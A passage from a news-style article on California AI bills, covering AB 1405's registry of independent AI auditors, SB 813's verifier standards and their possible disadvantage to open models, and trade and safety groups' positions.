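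Its companion, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors and requires them to be financially independent of the companies they assess, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Newsom signed both bills, Mondaq reports. The bills partly address the New York investors' complaint that qualified auditors are scarce. After two years of registering auditors, a state could require audits with less risk of delay.

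Neither law requires anything of an open developer unless it sells audits itself, but the standards could put open models at a disadvantage. Under the July version of SB 813, verifiers would judge whether a model had reached an appropriate level of risk and would maintain it, and whether it needed monitoring after release. Nobody can honestly promise that a model will stay at that level of risk if any user can remove its safeguards. If the working groups that advise on the final standards keep that test, only closed models could earn the state's designation.

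The designation would still be worth having. The BSA, a software association that also opposed SB 53, argued that a state label can carry weight with customers, courts and the public. It objected that California might depart from international standards, and said the state should rely on existing systems for accrediting auditors. The bill forced no developer to do anything, but technology trade associations still opposed it, while AI-safety groups supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The digital-rights and open-source groups that had fought SB 1047 ran no prominent campaign for or against it.
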